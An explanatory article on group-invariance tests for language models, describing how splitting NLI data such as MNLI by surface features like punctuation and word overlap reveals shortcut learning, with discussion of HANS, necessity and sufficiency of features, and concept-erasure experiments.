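# Group-invariance tests for language models: training on one group of examples and testing on another

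## What the test asks, with the background it needs

A group-invariance test examines how much the rule a language model has learned depends on a superficial property of its texts. The experimenter splits a labelled dataset in two by that property, such as punctuation or the number of words two sentences share, trains a model on one part and measures its accuracy on the other. The aim is to find out whether the rule behind a model's good score on a task would still work if the property changed.

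Such properties are surface features, meaning anything a program can compute about a text without understanding it, and models react to them. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) added the typesetting code LaTeX to mathematics questions without changing their meaning, then gave both versions to Tülu 3, an open model whose training data are public. Tülu 3 was less accurate on the LaTeX version. The researchers traced the drop to one of the model's mathematics datasets, in which 23% of the questions contained LaTeX (against 0.07% in the other mathematics sets) and 65% of the answers used a Python package for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run that package, but it wrote code for it more often when a question contained LaTeX, and sometimes made up the output. Nobody had meant to teach it this behavior, which could not be detected from its score on the original questions.

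### Why a random split is not enough

The simplest setting for the question is classification, where a model reads a text and picks one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Developers usually build a classifier by fine-tuning, which means taking a model that has already learned about language by predicting words in a large body of text and training it further on correctly labeled examples. The result is a decision rule, a mapping from any input to a label. Developers don't write this rule themselves, and it is hard to work out from the finished model, so they judge it by its accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly.

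Standard tests of language models measure accuracy on examples that the model has not seen. *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for non-specialists, gives as the cardinal rule of experiments in the field that nobody may use the test data for anything before the final test. The standard procedure is to shuffle the dataset and split it at random into a training part and a test part. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on an accidental pattern present in both parts. Suppose that, because of how the data was collected, nine in ten positive reviews end in an exclamation mark and hardly any negative ones do. A random split will leave about the same proportions in the test reviews, so a model that looks only for exclamation marks will score well.

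In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three rules also work on a random sample of similar pictures, so a high score on such a test doesn't show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the objects, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned position.

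Position is a spurious feature here, meaning that it predicts the label in this data but does not by itself determine it. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious feature instead of the intended reasoning.

The amount by which a random split overstates a model's performance depends on the task. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared random splits with fresh text from similar sources on seven language tasks. In one task, a classifier had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. It made about 80% fewer errors than guessing on random splits, but 45% fewer on new text. The researchers also split the data by a surface feature, sentence length, testing on the longest sentences (roughly a tenth of the data) and training on the rest. Averaged over the tasks, this halved the squared error of the performance estimate,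 though it still overestimated performance on new text for five of the seven.

They wanted a better forecast of accuracy in use, which is not quite the aim of a group-invariance test, but they used the same method of deliberately making the training and test texts differ in a known respect. Random splits are still a sensible way to find out how a model does on text like its training data. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers on evaluation and concluded that no one split is right for every purpose.

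### Natural language inference and word overlap

Most of the work on this kind of test uses natural language inference, or NLI. A model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it, meaning it leaves the hypothesis open. In an invented example, the premise "The museum opened a second gallery in May" entails "The museum has more than one gallery," contradicts "The museum has never had a second gallery," and is neutral towards "The second gallery shows photographs."

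The most important dataset here is MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It holds about 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. The premises come from ten genres of American English, including fiction, travel guides, government documents and telephone calls. For each premise, one of 387 hired workers wrote three hypotheses: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. The three labels are therefore about equally common. The test set contains 2,000 randomly chosen examples from each genre, and five of the ten genres do not occur in the training data, which allows a check on unfamiliar genres. But workers did the same writing exercise for every genre, so habits that the exercise encouraged can appear in all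 of them.

One such habit concerns lexical overlap, which in NLI is normally the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. For example, MNLI pairs the premise "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11" with the hypothesis "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11." The premise contains ten of the hypothesis's eleven words, all but "got", so the overlap is 0.91. The label is entailment. Another example pairs the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" with the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." Only "I" recurs, so the overlap is 0.1. The label is neutral. Someone asked to write a sentence that must be true given the premise will presumably stay close to the premise's wording.

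McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MNLI training pairs with full overlap, meaning that every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and does not in 261, so "entailment" is the right answer 89% of the time, against about a third in the dataset as a whole. The 261 exceptions are weaker evidence against equating overlap with entailment than their number suggests, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model can handle those with a second crude rule about negation. The researchers then tested four models trained on MNLI, ranging from one that ignored word order to BERT, a leading language model of the time, on new pairs with full overlap. The models nearly always answered "entailment", whether or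 not it was correct.

Those new pairs make up HANS, the Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. Its design targets three shortcuts, each a special case of the one before:

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails anything built from its words. This fails for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors."
- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The judges heard the actors resigned" and "The judges heard the actors."
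- Constituent: the premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. This fails for "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept."

For each shortcut, the researchers wrote five sentence templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. All 30,000 pairs have full overlap and exactly half are entailed, so a model that equates overlap with entailment gets every entailed pair right and every other pair wrong. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that were all plausible together, so that a model wouldn't reject a hypothesis just because it sounds odd. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the grammatical patterns the sentences needed.

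Recent work still finds the overlap problem. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface features of MNLI as small true-or-false programs, without telling it what to look for. The features that remained after statistical filtering and further checks on BERT and its successor RoBERTa again included overlap and negation. New datasets show the pattern too. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, average overlap (by a slightly different measure) is 0.41 for entailment, 0.34 for contradiction and 0.30 for neutral pairs, even after filtering to shrink the difference.

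The evidence for larger and more recent models is less direct. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that large models did better on metaphor datasets with more overlap between premise and hypothesis, but sentence length varied along with overlap, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares how models from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families internally represent a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. The original sentence's representation was often closer to that of the sentence with similar words than to that of the paraphrase. This happened less in the later layers but was never confined to the early ones. A model may still answer correctly despite such representations.

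### The test in four steps

HANS examines a finished model with specially written sentences, and some of those use constructions that are rare in MNLI. A model may fail on them for that reason alone. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, used a design that needs no new sentences, because it works by controlling what the model trains on. It has four steps:

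1. Choose a surface feature and fix a rule for computing it, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise.
2. Divide the dataset into two groups by the value of the feature, for example pairs with high overlap and pairs with low overlap.
3. Train a model on one group only, and hold back some of that group's examples.
4. Measure the model's accuracy on the held-back examples, and then on examples from the other group.

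The experimenter then starts again from a fresh copy of the original model, with the two groups in exchanged roles.

A group here is the set of all examples that share a value of the chosen feature, whatever their labels. The term is unrelated to groups in algebra, and the examples need not be about groups of people.

A(s→t) is the accuracy of a model trained on group s and tested on group t. The groups are H (high overlap) and L (low overlap), so the full experiment yields four accuracies. Each row below shows the results for one trained model.

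| | Tested on H | Tested on L |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on H | A(H→H), in-group | A(H→L), cross-group |
| Trained on L | A(L→H), cross-group | A(L→L), in-group |

In-group accuracy, A(s→s), is accuracy on held-out examples from the group that the model trained on. Cross-group accuracy, A(s→t) with t different from s, is accuracy on the group left out of training. The raw gap of a trained model is the first minus the second:

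raw gap = A(s→s) − A(s→t)

In an invented example, A(H→H) is 0.88 and A(H→L) is 0.71, so the raw gap for the model trained on H is 0.17, or 17 percentage points. The model trained on L can have a different raw gap. If A(L→L) is 0.80 and A(L→H) is 0.78, its gap is only 2 points. A raw gap is negative when a model does better on the group it wasn't trained on.

Joshi and colleagues reason that a model whose rule does not depend on the feature should do equally well on both groups, so the raw gap should be near zero. They tested RoBERTa this way, using as the feature either an added punctuation mark, which is irrelevant to the label, or word overlap, which is often relevant.

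Another common way to test whether a model depends on a feature is to edit a text and check that the prediction stays the same. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also call this an invariance test, so the two methods are easy to confuse. In one of their tests, they replaced place names in tweets about airlines, which should not change the sentiment, and a commercial sentiment model failed in 20.8% of cases. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, apply the idea to free-text answers, using about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. An edit check works on a finished model and needs no correct labels, since it only compares two outputs. But the edit must leave the correct answer unchanged, and such edits are hard to find for word overlap. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails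 "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the second sentence removes the entailment as well as reducing the overlap. A group-invariance test involves no edits, but it requires training a model for the purpose. It compares accuracy on two collections of different texts, each with its own correct labels, to assess whether what a model learns from one kind of text is enough for another.

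A gap of 17 points means that accuracy was 17 points lower on the other group's texts. We would need more evidence than the two accuracies to conclude that the gap shows how much the model relies on the feature, because that is an explanation of the gap rather than a measurement.

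## The original experiment on punctuation and word overlap

The four-step test comes from research on data balancing, a common remedy for shortcuts. If most high-overlap pairs in a training set are entailments, developers can discard entailments at random until the three labels are equally common among high-overlap pairs. High overlap then no longer predicts the label. Joshi and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained on balanced data performs equally well regardless of the feature's value.

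Of their two features, punctuation is irrelevant to the label. They call word overlap a necessary feature because changing it often changes the correct label, although overlap alone does not determine the label. They define the difference using probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. They expected balancing to be enough for punctuation but not for overlap.

### Groups and labels

Both splits use MNLI. For punctuation, one group contains examples that end in "!!" and the other contains examples that do not. The researchers added the exclamation marks themselves. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, a 2022 talk by He He, one of the paper's three authors, describes adding them to neutral pairs. Some entailments and contradictions must have received them too, or the researchers could not have balanced the labels afterwards.

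For overlap, the high group contains pairs above 0.8 and the low group contains pairs below 0.2. The experiment excludes all pairs in between. A ten-word hypothesis needs at least nine shared words to be in the high group and at most one to be in the low group. The pair about American 11, at 0.91, is in the high group, and the pair about the lacto-vegetarian, at 0.1, is in the low group.

The researchers then subsampled the training data so that the three labels were equally common within each group. For example, a hypothetical group with 600 entailments, 200 neutral pairs and 200 contradictions would be reduced to 200 of each. Without this step, a model trained on high-overlap pairs would learn that "entailment" is usually the right answer, and it would lose accuracy on low-overlap pairs because entailments are rarer there. After subsampling, a model that always gives the same answer gets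 a third of the pairs right in either group.

### The training recipe

The model was RoBERTa-large, which has the same architecture as the large version of BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. The researchers fine-tuned it for three epochs, or passes through the training data, in batches of 32 pairs. They adjusted its weights with Adam, a standard optimization algorithm, using a learning rate (which scales each adjustment) of 0.00001. The maximum input length was 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). They kept MNLI's original split between training and development examples. Each run took less than 12 hours on a single graphics card.

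Three epochs is a normal amount of fine-tuning, but it may be too little for rare patterns. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI for 20 epochs. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs levelled off after about three epochs, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. That gain came from patterns that were rare but present in the training data, so we can't infer from it whether longer training would also help with a group that the model never trained on.

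### Results

Joshi and colleagues trained one model on examples with "!!" and tested it on examples with and without "!!". Accuracy was nearly the same on both sets.

The result could have been different, because a meaningless mark can mislead a model if it predicts the label in training. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, put a made-up token in front of every hypothesis in SNLI, the predecessor of MNLI. Each label had its own token, and in training the token matched the correct label in 80% of pairs on average. BERT then scored 93.5% on test pairs with the same match rate, but 79.2% on pairs where the token never matched the correct label. A copy of BERT trained without the tokens scored 90.0% and 88.9% on the same two tests. In the "!!" experiment, the labels were balanced, so the mark did not help predict them.

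The overlap result was very different. The model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, and worst on the entailments among them. Joshi and colleagues published these results as bars without printed values, and He He presented them the same way in the talk, so the bars show a clear drop but not its exact size.

The bars show accuracy separately for entailment, neutral and contradiction, which matters because an average can hide a failure on one label. If accuracy on entailment fell by 30 points and accuracy on the other two labels stayed the same, overall accuracy on a balanced group would fall by only 10 points.

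A model that misses low-overlap entailments is behaving as if low overlap were a sign of non-entailment. Balancing the labels was meant to prevent this, and Joshi and colleagues stress that the training data contained no correlation between overlap and label. But balancing labels across the high-overlap group as a whole does not fully guarantee this, because overlap still varies from 0.8 to 1 within the group. McCoy and colleagues found that most MNLI training pairs with full overlap are entailments. If entailments still cluster at full overlap after subsampling, and the other labels cluster nearer 0.8, a model could learn that more overlap makes entailment more likely and apply the same rule to low-overlap pairs. Balancing the labels at each level of overlap would rule this out.

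Joshi and colleagues also show results in only one direction for each feature, from high overlap to low and from "!!" to no "!!". For overlap, this gives A(H→H) and A(H→L), but not A(L→L) or A(L→H). The most serious omission is A(L→L), which would show how well RoBERTa-large does on low-overlap entailments after training on such pairs. If that accuracy were also low, much of the drop would be due to the difficulty of the pairs. For punctuation, we don't know how a model trained without "!!" would perform on examples that contain it.

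### Why the overlap groups differ

Joshi and colleagues suggest that entailments in the two overlap groups call for different knowledge. They give one invented pair for each group:

- High overlap: "It stayed cold for the whole week" entails "It stayed cold for the entire week." A model only needs to know that "whole" and "entire" mean the same.
- Low overlap: "He lives in the northern part of Canada" entails "He stays in a cold place." A model has to know something about the climate of Canada.

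A model trained on the first kind of pair gets plenty of practice with synonyms and little with geography. It could therefore learn everything it can from its training group and still fail on the other group. He He explains this in terms of core features, which are the features that determine the label. With an irrelevant feature such as "!!", the core features are the same in both groups, so what a model learns in one works in the other. With a necessary feature, the core features change from group to group, and the model has to deal with features that were rare or absent in training.

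The second example illustrates the idea of low overlap but does not belong to the low group. Two of the hypothesis's six words, "he" and "in", occur in the premise, so its overlap is 0.33 and the pair would have been left out of the experiment.

For the difference in knowledge, the paper cites *TaxiNLI* by Joshi, Aditya and colleagues (2020), whose first author is a different Joshi. Two trained annotators marked the kinds of reasoning needed in 10,071 MNLI pairs. The "lexical" category covers pairs whose texts differ only by a few added, removed or replaced words. The "world" category covers pairs that require knowledge of named entities, events or a specialist domain. BERT and RoBERTa did well on linguistic categories and poorly on world knowledge.

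This makes the explanation plausible but supports it only indirectly. The *TaxiNLI* annotations sort pairs by the type of reasoning involved, which need not correspond to word overlap. Its own example of a lexical pair has the hypothesis "It has been cold for the whole week." At most five of those eight words occur in the premise, so the overlap is well below the 0.8 threshold. World knowledge was also one of the three categories on which the annotators agreed least. A direct check would label the reasoning in each overlap group and see whether the model's errors fall on the pairs that need world knowledge.

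There is independent evidence that low-overlap entailments are hard for these models, even without one-group training. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, trained the smaller RoBERTa-base on the whole of MNLI and tested it on SNLI pairs sorted by overlap. They merged neutral pairs and contradictions into one class. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Overlap | Entailed pairs | Other pairs |
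|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 0.8 to below 1 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Above 0 to below 0.2 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 77.2 | 93.6 |

Accuracy on entailments falls by 27 points between the second row and the second-to-last, even though this model was trained on pairs of every kind. Some of the drop that Joshi and colleagues saw would therefore probably have occurred whichever group they had trained on. Rajaee and colleagues interpret the pattern as a bias that the model learned from MNLI, where low overlap signals non-entailment. The pattern could also reflect a lack of knowledge, because a model that does not know that living in northern Canada implies cold would also tend to answer "not entailed".

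The table also shows that accuracy on pairs that are not entailed drops from 92.7% just below full overlap to 17.6% at full overlap. The high group, which runs from 0.8 to 1, includes both kinds of pairs, so its average depends on what share of them have full overlap.

Another experiment by Joshi and colleagues supports the idea that overlap is hard to separate from the information a model needs. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on data in which the feature (overlap or punctuation) was independent of the label, then tried to erase the feature from the model's internal representation of each pair, a list of 1,024 numbers. Their method trains a simple classifier to detect the feature in those numbers, removes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats. After about 300 rounds, the classifier could no longer detect overlap well, and the model's accuracy had dropped sharply on high-overlap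 pairs that are not entailed, with a smaller drop over all pairs. Erasing punctuation in the same way did little harm, so the damage was not just from removing so many directions. This fits their account of overlap as a necessary feature, though it leaves open which kind of knowledge each group requires.

### What follows for data balancing

Joshi and colleagues conclude that balancing works for irrelevant features but may not be enough for necessary ones. When label frequencies are equal across groups, the feature no longer predicts the label, which removes one reason for a model to perform differently across them. But balancing doesn't supply knowledge that only one group requires. It can still help, since Rajaee and colleagues found that when there were only a few training examples, balancing them by overlap partly prevented the bias from developing.

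For necessary features, Joshi and colleagues recommend more examples of the rarer patterns, or larger models. They base the second suggestion on the work of Tu and colleagues, who trained models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. BERT-base scored 62.5%, BERT-large 71.4%, RoBERTa-base 74.1% and RoBERTa-large 77.1%.

But these gains seem to depend on what is in the training data. Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailed MNLI pairs with full word overlap. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently.) When Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from the training set, starting with those with the highest overlap, accuracy on HANS fell. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models performed close to chance. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a similar drop. They concluded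 that pretraining helps models learn from a few counterexamples but does not let them extrapolate to patterns missing from the training data.

Rajaee and colleagues first trained a model on all of MNLI, then trained it further on pairs that a simpler model had failed to learn or had forgotten. Leaving the counterexamples out of the second stage made little difference. This doesn't directly contradict Tu and colleagues, since the model had already trained on the counterexamples in the first stage, but it suggests that counterexamples are not the only source of improvement.

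In the overlap experiment, the training set contained no low-overlap pairs, whatever their labels. A developer who wants a model to handle such pairs can add them to the training data, but a group-invariance test requires leaving them out. Balanced labels alone are therefore no reason to expect equal accuracy across the groups.

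## Choosing a feature and deciding whether the model should ignore it

The choice of feature determines what counts as a good result. A model that has learned the task should do equally well on both groups if the correct label never depends on the feature. If the label sometimes does depend on it, the model has to respond to the feature, and accuracy may legitimately differ between the groups. In a second talk, *Hard battles and easy victories in robustifying NLP models*, He (2022) says that models should be invariant to irrelevant features and sensitive to necessary ones.

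You can't tell from correlations in the dataset alone whether the model should ignore a feature. The film title "Titanic" may correlate with positive reviews only because famous films tend to get good ones. The word "not" correlates with contradiction in NLI partly because workers hired to write the examples often negate the premise when they need a contradiction, and partly because negation does change what a sentence means.

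### Necessity and sufficiency

Joshi and colleagues separate irrelevant from necessary features with two probabilities from research on causality. Both concern the correct label a text would have if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same. Let X be the feature, x its value, y a label and c the rest of the text. Y(X = x) is the correct label when we set X to x.

The probability of necessity is

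PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y, c )

PN is the chance that an example with the feature and the label y would no longer have the label y if the feature were replaced with something else that fits the context.

The probability of sufficiency is

PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y, c )

PS is the chance that an example's label becomes y when the feature is added, given that the example lacked the feature and had a different label.

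Neither formula involves a model. Both probabilities vary from text to text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over contexts to get one number per feature. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS. Context can nearly always change a feature's effect, so almost every feature of language is somewhat spurious by this definition. In practice, they suggest treating features with a high PS as genuine. Among spurious features, they call those with a low PN irrelevant and those with a high PN necessary, but they set no numerical boundary between low and high PN.

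"Titanic" is the easy case. If we replace it with "Ip Man" in "Titanic is great", the review stays positive, so PN is 0. If we replace another title with "Titanic" in a negative review, the review stays negative, so PS is 0 too. There are exceptions, such as "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where the title makes the review positive, but they hardly affect the average.

The word "not" is sometimes necessary for a contradiction, but it is not sufficient for one. The premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", and replacing "not" with "probably" removes the contradiction, so "not" is necessary there. It is not necessary in the contradiction between "The woman was happy" and "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'", which remains if another word replaces "not". The premise "I love dogs" shows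 why "not" is not sufficient. Negating the hypothesis "I love dogs" turns an entailment into a contradiction, but the hypothesis "I love cats" is neutral and stays neutral when negated to "I don't love cats".

Word overlap is harder. Joshi and colleagues start from the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and change one word of an entailed hypothesis at a time:

| Hypothesis | Correct label | Overlap |
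|---|---|---|
| The actor paid the doctor | Entailment | 1.0 |
| The teacher paid the doctor | Neutral | 0.8 |
| The actor liked the doctor | Neutral | 0.8 |
| The actor paid the guard | Neutral | 0.8 |
| An actor paid the doctor | Entailment | 0.8 |

Three of the four changes alter the label, so the PN would be 0.75 if all four were equally likely. High overlap is not sufficient for entailment, since HANS includes high-overlap pairs that are not entailed.

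However, these edits only lower the overlap from 1.0 to 0.8, while the low group in the original experiment lies below 0.2. To get below 0.2, we would have to rewrite the whole hypothesis, and the label would then depend on how we rewrote it. For example, "Someone compensated a physician" shares no words with the premise and still follows from it. How necessary overlap is therefore depends on how we change it, and a figure for one-word replacements may not apply to the much larger difference between the groups.

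### Estimating necessity from relabelled examples

*Beyond Surface Structure* (2024), a study of language models' comprehension, points out that PN can be calculated from the dataset as it stands only if the label is monotonic in the feature, meaning that adding the feature never moves an example away from the label in question. Negation fails this condition. With the premise "I don't love dogs", adding a negation to the hypothesis "I love dogs" turns a contradiction into an entailment. To calculate PN for negation, someone therefore has to change the texts and label them again.

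To do this, Joshi and colleagues masked the feature, had RoBERTa-large (a model trained to guess hidden words) fill the gap with a different word, and labelled the new examples themselves. They used 20 randomly chosen examples. The last two columns below are calculated from their estimates, assuming 20 examples per feature and using the Wilson method, which suits small samples.

| Feature | Estimated PN | Labels changed | 95% interval |
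|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.8 | 16 of 20 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| Word overlap | 0.7 | 14 of 20 | 0.48 to 0.85 |
| Punctuation | 0 | 0 of 20 | 0 to 0.16 |

The sample is large enough to separate overlap from punctuation but not to rank negation above overlap, because those two differ by only two examples. We would need about 290 examples of each feature to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 0.8 and 0.7. Joshi and colleagues don't state whether they used 20 examples per feature or 20 in all. If they used 20 in all, or about seven per feature, the upper limit for punctuation would rise to 0.35 and the lower limit for overlap would fall to 0.36, so even the difference between overlap and punctuation would be marginal.

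A larger sample would not fix two other problems. The first is that every edit changes something besides the feature. *Compared to What?* (2026), a critique of experiments that edit prompts, calls every such edit a compound treatment because it combines the variable of interest with the words that express it. Replacing "actor" with "teacher" lowers the overlap, but it also changes who paid the doctor, and this second change removes the entailment.

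The other problem is that annotators may relabel the edited examples wrongly. In *Truth or Twist?* (2025), human annotators judged that the label had changed in every edited SNLI example they saw, while language models judged that it had changed in fewer. The study suggests that inserted keywords swayed the humans. Annotators who know which word has changed may likewise overestimate PN.

### Competing standards for a spurious feature

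Other researchers have proposed general standards that don't distinguish irrelevant from necessary features. Each has different consequences for a dataset split in two.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in a language understanding task, no single feature should be informative about the label. Formally, for every feature x, P(y | x) should be the same for every label y. They accept that "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because it can also occur in sarcastic or negated sentences. Applied to a split, their standard requires all labels to be equally common within each group, which subsampling achieves. The standard is a condition on the data and doesn't set a target for accuracy.

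They test for violations with

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p̂ is the share of examples with the feature that have a given label, p₀ is the share expected if the feature were uninformative, and n is the number of examples with the feature. We can apply this to the MNLI pairs with full overlap that McCoy and colleagues counted. Of 2,419 pairs, 89% are entailments, against an expected third, so z is about 58. Even the strict threshold that Gardner and colleagues used for 28,000 words at once is only about 5.

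Meeting this standard for one feature doesn't ensure that other features meet it. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give a training set of four phrases in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, yet a model can memorise the word pairs and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the pairs as well moves the problem to longer combinations, and balancing every combination leaves the model nothing to learn from.

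Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, put the condition on the model instead. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if the feature Z had the value z, with all else fixed. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Edit checks, such as swapping place names in tweets, test this condition directly. But we never observe both versions of a naturally written text, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what invariance implies for ordinary data. The answer depends on what causes what:

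- If the label comes first and shapes the text, predictions must be independent of the feature among examples with the same label. MNLI arguably fits this description, since workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label. Accuracy on entailments would then have to be the same in both groups, and likewise for the other two labels.
- If the text comes first, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and some outside cause links the feature to the label, predictions must be independent of the feature overall. The model then has to predict each label equally often in both groups, which need not make its accuracy equal.

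These conditions follow from invariance but don't establish it. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved that no such independence condition limits how often a prediction would change if the feature changed. For example, if a model calls half the texts in each group positive, changing the feature might alter none of its predictions or all of them. So equal accuracy in a group-invariance test cannot prove that the model is invariant.

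Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a toy grammar of restaurant reviews to show that the standards of Gardner and Veitch are also independent of each other. Each sentence names a food, then has a verb such as "was" or "wasn't" and an adjective. Only the verb and adjective determine the sentiment.

Suppose first that 40% of the sentences praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi. Then 80% of the pizza sentences are positive, so "pizza" is informative about the label and uninformativeness fails. Invariance still holds, because swapping "pizza" for "sushi" never changes the correct label.

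Suppose that four sentences are equally common: "The pizza was delicious", "The pizza wasn't disappointing", "The pizza was disappointing" and "The pizza wasn't delicious". The first two are positive and the last two are negative. No single word predicts the label, so uninformativeness holds. But changing "was" to "wasn't" always reverses the label, so invariance fails. Eisenstein adds that real language will almost never satisfy uninformativeness for all words at once, and concludes that identifying harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task.

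Joshi and colleagues reply that neither standard fits necessary features. The correct label changes with a necessary feature, so a model that ignored the feature would make mistakes. For the same reason, we shouldn't expect the feature to be uninformative in natural data. This seems right for negation and overlap. They also claim that a feature with zero PN and PS leaves all labels equally likely, but that holds only when nothing else links the feature to the label. Their own "Titanic" example and Eisenstein's pizza example are both counterexamples.

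*Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) proposes a compromise in which a feature's effect on the model's prediction should equal its true average effect on the label. For example, film reviewers often write a rating such as "8/10" into the text. The rating can mislead a model if the rest of the review is clearly negative, but it helps if the rest is ambiguous, so its effect should be above zero. If a feature is irrelevant, its true effect is zero, and the standard reduces to invariance on average. Estimating the effect requires similar texts with and without the feature. This is possible for a rating but hardly for overlap, because we can't change overlap while keeping the words the same.

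### Evidence from the model's internal representations

If a model needs a feature to do the task, erasing that feature from its representations should lower its accuracy, while erasing an irrelevant feature should not. The erasure experiment described above tested this prediction. Removing overlap lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy, and removing punctuation barely lowered it.

The method is called iterative null-space projection. If w is the direction that the detecting classifier uses in a given round, scaled to length 1, the representation z becomes

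z′ = z − (w·z)w

Joshi and colleagues also tried negation. Accuracy stayed much higher than it did for overlap, then dropped suddenly.

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a classifier trained to detect a feature can also pick up task information, even when the feature alone is enough to classify every example correctly. Suppose a representation has two numbers, the first for the task and the second for the feature. If the detector learns the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), projecting out that direction turns (1, 3) into (−0.8, 0.6). This changes the sign of the task value, although the aim was to remove only the feature. In their experiments, projection damaged classifiers that had never used the feature, or made them start using it, even when the feature and the label were uncorrelated. They warn against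 treating a loss of accuracy after projection as proof that a model relied on the feature. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) also lists loss of task information as a known defect of such methods.

The punctuation result is only a partial control because "!!" has nothing to do with entailment, so its detector is less likely to pick up task information by mistake. The experiment does not determine how much the model uses overlap itself.

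A second experiment measured how easily a linear classifier can extract each feature from the model. Accuracy is a blunt measure for this, because a classifier may reach a high score only after a lot of training. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore measure how many bits it takes to transmit the feature's values to someone who already has the representations. The more easily the classifier learns the feature, the fewer bits it takes. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, convert this into a ratio:

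compression = bits needed when guessing uniformly / bits needed with the classifier

Encoding a yes-or-no feature for 1,000 examples takes 1,000 bits with guessing alone. A compression of 47.6 reduces this to 21 bits, and a compression of 3.5 reduces it to 286.

Joshi and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with four methods that weaken the link between feature and label. For the punctuation feature, they added "!!" to 25% of MNLI examples and made 90% of those neutral.

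| Training method | Overlap | Negation | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling to balance labels | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Group-DRO (minimises the loss on the worst group) | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |
| Product of experts (trains alongside a biased model) | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss (gives less weight to examples a biased model gets right) | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |

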